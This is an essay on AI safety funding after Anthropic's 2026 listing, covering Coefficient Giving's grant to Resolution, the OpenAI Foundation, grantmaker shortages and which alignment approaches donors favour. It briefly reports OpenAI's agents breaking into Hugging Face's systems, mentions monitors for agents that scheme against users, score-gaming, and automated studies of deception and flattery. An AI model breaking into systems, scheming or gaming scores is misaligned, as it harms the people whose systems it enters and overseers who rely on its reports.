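Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan for "semiautomated alignment theory", in which researchers direct AI systems that do part of the theoretical work. Resolution argues that the best systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists can check their results in more ways than experimenters who try to raise a score. For example, a computer can check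 a formal proof, while a model's score on a safety test can improve without the model becoming safer. Resolution will also run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs.

The grant has a base of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Because these conditions concern growth, Coefficient can check them without deciding whether a theorem matters. This is useful because few people can judge theorems in this field. Coefficient is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise money from others after its approach has some success.

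Coefficient also moved quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its long review of MIRI in 2016 had led to a grant of only $500,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because Irving had a long record in the subject and MIRI's work was unusually hard to categorize. But Coefficient has also changed its procedure, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it.

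Other awards in 2026 were also large and quick. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, compared with about $20 million in 2021 and 2022 combined. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years. Twelve days after first talking to Coefficient Giving, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, got an initial $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Through a call named *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations.

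Coefficient is in a hurry partly because it expects much more money to arrive. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it wants to build up the field now so that later donations are used well.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Most of that expected money depends on two companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion.

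Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Forbes estimated earlier in 2026 that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. If their stakes are still about that size, the pledges cover a tenth of Anthropic and were worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not said how much would go to alignment.

Anthropic's employees have pledged shares as well, and the company matches their donations. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic could donate three shares for each one that early staff gave, and that about half of all employees take part. The matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. The staff's money may go to more varied causes than the founders', since it belongs to many people who can disagree about where it should go.

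Anthropic's own contribution is a new fund holding 5% of its shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will keep research on AI safety and interpretability in-house, because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit, and will use the fund for other kinds of giving. It mentions large donations to traditional non-profits and payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. An independent alignment institute could still qualify as a non-profit, but the plan does not reserve any money for alignment.

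The money also has not left Anthropic. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the October announcement with the company's registration filing and found that a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary holds the shares. Until the fund has its own governance, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or which causes it would support.

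The board may also add up to 2% more of the company's shares each time the price rises another 50%. The first step would be at $124.50, 50% above the $83 listing price, and the price would have to be above that level on at least 90 of 120 trading days. If Anthropic does well, the fund will own more shares, each worth more.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI and owns about 26% of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

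Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of that sum. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of it.

Little of this is clearly for alignment. The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes, covering life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience". The life sciences programme has committed more than $125 million to public datasets for medical research, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes as a way to help with many diseases at once. The civil society programme's grants include $50 million for 163 local non-profits, listed in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). Alignment would fit under AI resilience, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and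 the effects of AI on young people.

The foundation's mission covers almost any use of AI, so it is a generalist funder. But its board has included an alignment specialist since September 2026, when Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI, joined.

### Pledged, available and granted

Headlines about a flood of money for AI safety tend to run together sums that are at very different distances from a researcher's salary.

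| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | About $150 billion at the listing price | Promised, for causes not yet chosen |
| Anthropic's fund | About $70 billion at the listing price | Set aside under the company board's control |
| OpenAI Foundation's holding | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Owned by a charity, in shares and share rights |
| OpenAI Foundation's recent approvals | $1 billion in eight months | Approved for all causes, partly paid |
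| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Committed, including security and training |
| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | For alignment research only |

The first three rows total nearly $390 billion, and almost none of it is earmarked for alignment. Large holders can't sell shares quickly without pushing down the price, and insiders at newly listed companies usually have to wait before they can sell. Donors may then leave the money in charitable accounts for years while they decide where to give it.

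*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports the best-known forecast of annual giving from AI wealth, by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. He expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has now listed. The figure covers all causes, and Coefficient has an interest in donors taking it seriously because it offers to advise them. Even so, if one-fortieth of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient expected to commit to it in 2026.

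### Very few people judge the grants

In late 2025, three people investigated grants for Coefficient's technical safety team. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other wealthy donors, had six grantmakers for AI. Julian Hazell of Coefficient estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. Coefficient has been hiring quickly since then. By an informal count, about 70 of its staff worked on AI safety by mid-2026, but many of them don't evaluate technical research.

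Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Its technical team roughly tripled over the year in which its grants rose from $40 million to $140 million, and Hazell thought each dollar still did about as much good. If so, worthwhile projects had been going unfunded because there were too few staff to assess them. One former grantmaker similarly remembers promising proposals waiting too long or failing for that reason. This evidence is weak because Coefficient was judging its own grants. Most were too recent to have produced much, and no outsider has compared them with the proposals it rejected.

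At the 2025 rate, each investigator handled about $47 million a year. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to alignment, funders would need about 85 investigators working at that rate to distribute that $4 billion in one year. The obvious recruits are experienced alignment researchers, but hiring them as grantmakers would leave fewer people doing the research.

Funders can get by with fewer judges by passing decisions to someone else. They can make bigger grants, as Coefficient did with Resolution, and let the grantee decide how to spend the money. Resolution will make some grants to outside researchers, so Irving's team will become another small funder. Funders can also pay for projects that someone else has already assessed. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project went to proposals that had passed the institute's expert review, and OpenAI had no say in the selection. This saves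 a lot of work, but it also means that more money is spent according to the same reviewers' preferences, so a new donor who wants to support something different needs their own judges.

The shortage of people who know enough to assess alignment work should ease as the field grows. For now, a few appointments at Coefficient, the UK institute and the OpenAI Foundation could affect the field's agenda more than another billion dollars would.

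### Donors who own the companies under study

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, well above the listing price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97 on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fund's 847 million shares were worth about $94 billion at the open and $82 billion at the close. The difference is roughly twelve times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

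Fluctuations on that scale needn't affect grants if a fund sells gradually and spreads its investments. But organisations may hire because the share price is high and then all have to cut back when it falls, as FTX's grantees did. Anthropic has large revenues, and its shares are unlikely to become worthless in a week, but a fall of half or more is quite possible for a young technology company.

Some older donors have a stake in Anthropic too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so Coefficient depends on AI valuations less than Anthropic's founders do. Still, the apparent variety of private donors protects the field less than it would if their fortunes came from unrelated industries.

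The connection has some advantage. If AI advances faster than expected, the companies' values will probably rise, and donors will have more to give when safety research is most needed. Oil shares would not provide this hedge. The hedge fails if investors lose faith in the companies' profits while the technology keeps improving, because the risks would then grow as the donors' money shrank.

The harder problem is that alignment researchers sometimes produce bad news about the companies. If a study exposed a serious flaw in Anthropic's models and the share price fell by 10% from its first-day close, the fund would lose about $8 billion, and the founders' pledges would lose more. Nobody has shown that the prospect of such losses has influenced a grant, and Anthropic's founders have said they want this research done. Coefficient's record is also somewhat reassuring. Redwood's chief scientist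 helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coefficient then greatly increased Redwood's funding. But Moskovitz had no comparable fortune dependent on OpenAI. A better test will come when a non-profit that depends on Anthropic shares for its funding has damaging findings to publish about Anthropic.

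## Which alignment approaches the new money is likely to favour

The people who give away the new AI fortunes will have to choose between approaches to alignment that look very different to outsiders. Anthropic's early staff can follow a machine learning experiment, but few of them could judge a proof in complexity theory, and most trustees and officials could judge neither. Funders who can't judge the work themselves tend to look for signs they can understand without help, as the Rockefeller trustees did when they approved Weaver's grants for new instruments.

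### Four visible features

Quick results matter because a programme officer has to report progress, often within a year or two. A score, such as the share of attacks a model resists, lets someone who can't follow a method see whether it worked. Credentials, such as a professorship or papers at leading conferences, let a funder trust an applicant without fully understanding the proposal. An approach within an existing discipline already has reviewers, journals and departments that might later hire its researchers.

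Many alignment researchers lack the usual credentials. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young people train, get funding and publish without leaving the field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit known for theory, says that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers. A science foundation that judges researchers by their journal articles will overlook some able people.

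The table gives rough ratings for six approaches. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Robustness research tries to keep a model safe under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Learning theory studies what a system can infer from data, and complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs. Complexity theorists have shown, for example, that a weak checker can sometimes verify a much more powerful system's answer by asking it well-chosen questions. People would need to do roughly the same with AI more capable than they are.

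| Approach | Quick results | Measurable score | Recognised credentials | Existing discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machine learning, security |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Interpretability | Yes | Partly | Yes | Machine learning |
| Learning and complexity theory | Sometimes | No, but others can check a proof | Yes | Theoretical computer science |
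| Agent foundations | Rarely | No | Rarely | None |
| Advocacy for slowing AI | Sometimes | Partly | Rarely | None |

### Six predictions

These ratings imply predictions about grants from outside the companies' own research budgets, and anyone could check those predictions at the end of 2030. The check should count money rather than papers, because a count of papers would make easily visible work look dominant even if donors had funded something else. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to include early work that is hard for outsiders to understand, but says that "in general we fail" and that it mostly covers work people can already write a paper about.

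Robustness has all four features, so science agencies and other funders that use ordinary academic review will probably give it more money than any kind of theory. Companies that give small grants seem to favour similar work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining, early signs that a model is gaming its score, and estimates of the worst that a released model could do.

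Evaluations are likely to receive a growing share of the money from funders tied to governments and AI companies, which need tests before they can decide whether to release or restrict a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. The prediction would be wrong if the share of these funders' money going to evaluations fell.

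The effect on interpretability is harder to predict. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. Nanda once thought it had a low chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of mattering a fair amount. The field's biggest bet was on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can recognise. Their results have been disappointing, and simpler methods have sometimes outperformed them. A DeepMind team gave them lower priority after they did poorly on practical tasks. New money will probably keep interpretability growing but shift it towards tools whose performance researchers can measure, such as lie detectors for models. Evidence against this prediction would be independent funders putting most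 of their interpretability money into complete explanations of how models work.

Learning theory and agent foundations can both take years to produce anything useful, but a learning theorist has a department, a publication record and hundreds of colleagues who can check a proof. Science agencies are therefore likely to fund learning and complexity theory well before they fund agent foundations. This prediction would be wrong if they supported both on similar terms. Agent foundations will probably depend on funders whose staff already know the field. That would be wrong if agencies without such staff made two or three sizeable grants for agent foundations after an ordinary open call.

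Advocacy for slowing AI will probably receive more money than it does now, but only a small share of what Anthropic's shareholders give. This prediction will be wrong if the shareholders support groups that want binding limits on AI about as generously as other AI safety donors do.

All six predictions assume that funders mostly want to justify their grants. Some funders instead look for work that nobody else will pay for. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at companies, work on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs. A donor who knows this has a good reason to fund other work. OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the UK's Alignment Project, saying it wanted to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs".

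### What money can buy quickly

Donors may pay mostly for measurable work even if they don't prefer it, because they can now buy it quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to address ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. A method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved.

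The leading methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the automated methods, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150.

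Still, Chen and colleagues put each agent at about $4 an hour, while they paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the price of the chips, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. A donor could pay for a thousand such runs next month, but could not hire a thousand alignment theorists.

The agents mostly produced variations on familiar ideas. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which is close to a published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the results were better in open-ended tests for power-seeking and worse for flattery. They also found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a method that worked elsewhere. Someone has to build several good tests before the agents can start, which is another reason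 to expect more money for evaluations.

Now that this work has become so cheap, it may need fewer donations. In a further experiment, one Claude model spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of a stronger model. Training on that data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. If companies can automate this work themselves, a philanthropist adds little by paying for more of it.

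The method also depends on having results that can be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, argues that in research where neither people nor AI can easily tell a good result from a bad one, automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that nobody notices. Developers could then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such research.

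### Judging the rest

If AI could also judge proposals, funders would need fewer experts, so automation would matter less to the balance between approaches. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, using research proposals written by a Claude model. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. *TASTE* kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than another on a five-point scale.

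The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60% of the time. Other researchers would have agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

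Other tests suggest that AI reviewers would be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) used 327 machine learning proposals that experts had rated for soundness. With ordinary instructions, models approved about 65% of the unsound ones. Telling the models to be much harsher cut this to about 15%, but shifted their mistakes towards rejecting good proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. In blind comparisons, experts found that the AI proposals fell behind the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a funder who judges by presentation will find them especially hard to reject.

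Hard-to-score research can therefore grow only about as fast as funders find people to do it and judge it. Suppose measurable work and theory each start with $10 million a year. If funding for measurable work doubles every year and funding for theory grows by 25%, after three years they receive $80 million and about $20 million. Theory's share falls from 50% to 20% even though its budget has almost doubled, and this can happen without any donor disliking theory.

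### Are visible problems the wrong ones?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks a tilt towards easily visible work may be worse than useless. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving the legible problems removes the visible reasons to wait, so it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

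Dai uses "legible" to describe problems, while a funder cares about whether it can follow a project. For example, "the model might lie to us" is easy to understand, but a mathematical project to prevent it may not be. Dai still expects the two kinds of legibility to overlap, because researchers and funders are likely to miss the same problems as policymakers. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* gives some examples of such problems, including the risk that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research. Dai concludes that explaining a hidden problem is nearly as valuable as solving it.

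The argument depends on leaders stopping when they see a problem, and readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults doesn't speed up the release, and it makes the released systems safer. Another objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that researchers may need to solve a visible problem in present models before they can attempt a deeper one. Someone else suggested that legible problems might be the more important ones, in which case Dai's advice would direct scarce researchers to less important work.

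These replies weaken the claim that legible work does harm, but they do little to weaken Dai's more modest point that people will neglect problems they can't see. The lesson for a funder is to pay some people to find and explain new problems. That work has no score, but its results should be understandable when it succeeds.

### Ambition and what it costs

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Braun complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank researchers who had tried to solve fundamental problems, even when they failed.

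Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies that steer people towards whatever matters to the company now. He disagreed about funding and doubted that the field needed more ambition. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical programme. But he thought the attempt to reverse-engineer whole models had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because able people could have worked on something else. He also thought the research's air of ambition had made it worse by encouraging people to overstate their progress.

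Shlegeris isn't a neutral judge, because he runs an organisation that does more immediately practical work and competes for the same researchers. Nanda's change of mind gives Shlegeris's argument some support from inside interpretability. But the loss Shlegeris describes is whatever work those researchers would have done otherwise, which nobody has measured. Part of interpretability's popularity may also have come from its quick results and good academic reputation rather than its ambition, and the same could be true of any fashionable approach.

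Braun replied that ambitious proposals are hard to evaluate because they seldom have good short-term milestones. He also gave the example of Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher on brain-like AI, who has funding but could probably earn ten times as much at an AI company. On this view, financial incentives can still favour company work even when independent research is funded.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker then said that, over the previous year, Coefficient had made at least $40 million in grants for technical research that used mathematics to seek stronger assurances of safety. The figure covered only grants to people who wanted to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and knew LessWrong's literature on it well. The grantmaker said it was more than Coefficient had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. Coefficient's technical team gave more than $140 million in 2025,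 so if the periods roughly match, about a quarter of that went to this research. Such a large share is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against theory at the field's largest funder. But it is not evidence about funders without such specialists on their staff, and few outsiders would recognise knowledge of the field's own literature, which the count required, as a credential.

### Theory that large funders already support

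Coefficient's grant to Resolution is the largest counterexample to the idea that funders avoid theory. Resolution describes its programme as a set of theoretical and experimental bets that could all fail. It argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be safe. It also thinks that a principled theory gives researchers better ways to filter out bad directions. A computer can check the proofs, but it can't show that a theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system, so those assumptions could contain the kind of unnoticed mistake that Irving and his co-authors fear.

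In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen reports that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team, aiming to create "new theory for understanding minds". Garrabrant was the lead author of MIRI's work on logical induction. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

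Agent foundations has none of the four features, yet a large generalist funder is now paying for it. This disproves the broad prediction that such funders won't support it, but not the narrower one that its funding will depend on people who know the field. Coefficient backed Irving, who had led research at a government institute, and Irving's organisation hired the team, most of whom lack his strong conventional credentials. If Irving left or changed his mind, the team might not find another funder.

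ARIA's programme in Britain has moved closer to what the four features would predict. David Dalrymple's original plan centred on proofs that an AI system's proposals were safe. *Safeguarded AI* now describes the aims as building software that lets many AI agents produce formally verified work and showing its value in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects. Cybersecurity has clear tests, ready customers and an established discipline. ARIA says that the core mission and the contracts for building the tools have not changed, and it attributes the shift to the rapid advance of AI. Dalrymple also stopped leading the programme around then, so the desire for visible results is only one possible cause.

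Smaller grants at the same agency have stayed closer to theory. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, or £7.5 million in total at most. One project, designed for alignment, tries to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Another verifies software that solves scheduling and other constraint problems. It looks like established computer science with an application to AI, and it could have been funded as something other than alignment research.

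The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded complexity theory alongside experiments through its Alignment Project, with money from partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. This fits the prediction that respected mathematical disciplines would do better than agent foundations with public funders. But this support may not be regular. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

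Including theory in a call for proposals does not guarantee that it will be funded. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research directions, including theoretical approaches, adversarial testing and ways to make models more transparent. How the money is divided among them depends on who applies and who reviews the applications. In the clearest cases where theory has received large sums, the funder had an insider to choose the work or people in an established discipline to vouch for it. Drexler's molecular manufacturing had neither kind of support inside the federal nanotechnology programme.

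### Donors with a stake in the industry

Some critics expect the new donors to exclude people for their conclusions, however good their credentials. In the spring of 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned that donations from its founders and staff would favour "corporate safety-washing" over activism against AI. He thought these donors would assume that alignment is solvable, that building more advanced AI helps to solve it, and that technical research reduces the danger more than regulation or protest does. He expected people who reject those assumptions to lose their place in the field, while a growing number of grant-funded researchers reassured the public.

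Others agreed that most Anthropic money would go to technical work but thought more independent donors would remedy this. Individuals can personally pay for lobbying, which American law largely prevents private foundations from doing. Some donors and advisers were already trying to help newcomers make small, quick grants without relying on the established funders.

Miller is probably right about where the money will go, but his fear that it will squeeze out opponents is a stronger claim. A group campaigning for a pause doesn't directly lose money when a laboratory gets a grant, since Anthropic's shareholders weren't funding the campaign before. But it could lose staff to better-paid technical jobs, or influence in a field where most people depend on company shares. Independent donors could help with salaries, but it's less clear that a few of them could make up for the lost influence.

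*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that funding has captured an organisation once dependence makes it less able to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if it has no such findings yet. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, since donors with the same colleagues, advisers and financial interests could produce this result without coordinating. It considers the objection that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another and some may fund the company's critics, but its argument needs only enough agreement among them to shift the overall pattern of funding.

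Unusually for this debate, the essay makes predictions for the next five years. It predicts that wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits, and that groups that had recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field's total funding. It also predicts that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds government or other non-industry money. The essay would be wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half the funding and the research led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

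The first prediction is easy to check, but confirming it would show dependence, not bias. The second could come true even if donors are unbiased, because advocacy groups will fall behind the average if technical research grows quickly due to its ability to absorb money. The essay doesn't solve this problem. A fairer test would compare how Anthropic's shareholders and wealthy people without AI shares divide their gifts between technical research and advocacy, counting only donors who can legally fund both.

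### Spreading the decisions

A funder can reach less visible work through regranting, which lets chosen individuals make grants that the funder's own staff might not understand. Some individual grantmakers have different tastes. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, for example, favours technical work ambitious enough to apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Its examples include the non-profit Orthogonal, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research at ALTER and John Wentworth's work, all of which would do poorly on the four visible features.

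The evidence that regranting leads to better research is thin. The FTX Future Fund tried it on the largest scale, but nobody seems to have compared its regrants with the grants its own staff chose. Regrantors also tend to know people like themselves. Resolution has a small regranting budget for outside alignment research and for services the whole field uses. This may help researchers whom Coefficient would miss, although Coefficient will still have chosen the person who picks the grants.

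Much of the new money may instead go through shared funds. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the funds that Coefficient has set up for different causes, which let outside donors contribute to grants that its staff have researched. Donors can then support mathematical work without understanding it themselves, but if most of them give this way, a few specialists will decide which research their money supports.

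Some funders try to separate ideas from the people who will carry them out. *What's wrong with grantmaking* recommends judging a project's value separately from the applicant's suitability. It gives the example of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which accepts proposals from people who don't expect to lead the project. The institute helps turn a selected idea into a plan, introduces it to donors and looks for someone to run it. Coefficient's staff do some of this too; *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes searching for founders as part of the job. This arrangement helps unknown people with good ideas, but it probably suits agent foundations badly, because an idea in that field is often an intuition that only its originator can develop.

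The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most developed method for using several judges. Each judge states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, given what the applicant has already received. The judges discuss the applications and can revise their figures. Software then simulates the result if each judge spent a share of the budget where they saw the most value. The donors see the results before making the final decision.

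Giving each judge a separate budget favours a proposal that one judge loves over one that everybody mildly likes. Suppose three judges score a strange theoretical project 9, 1 and 1, and a sensible benchmark 5, 5 and 5. The benchmark wins on average score, 5 to 3.7, but with separate budgets the first judge can fund the theoretical project without the others' agreement. Carson and colleagues found that biomedical researchers tended to favour such divisive proposals, which gives this some indirect support.

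Baig and colleagues provide further indirect evidence. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which proposals they preferred only an estimated 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, so an applicant's fate could depend heavily on who read the proposal. Using several judges with separate budgets reduces the effect of a single unlucky reading. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals and only their strongly held judgements were counted. Some of the disagreements had come from misreadings, which discussion can fix. Others were about whether a technique would work, and discussing those might lead a proposal's only supporter to give up on a good idea. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment can't show whether the researchers chose better after talking or only more alike. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could learn more from its own records by comparing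 the outcomes of projects that one judge championed with those of projects that most judges supported.
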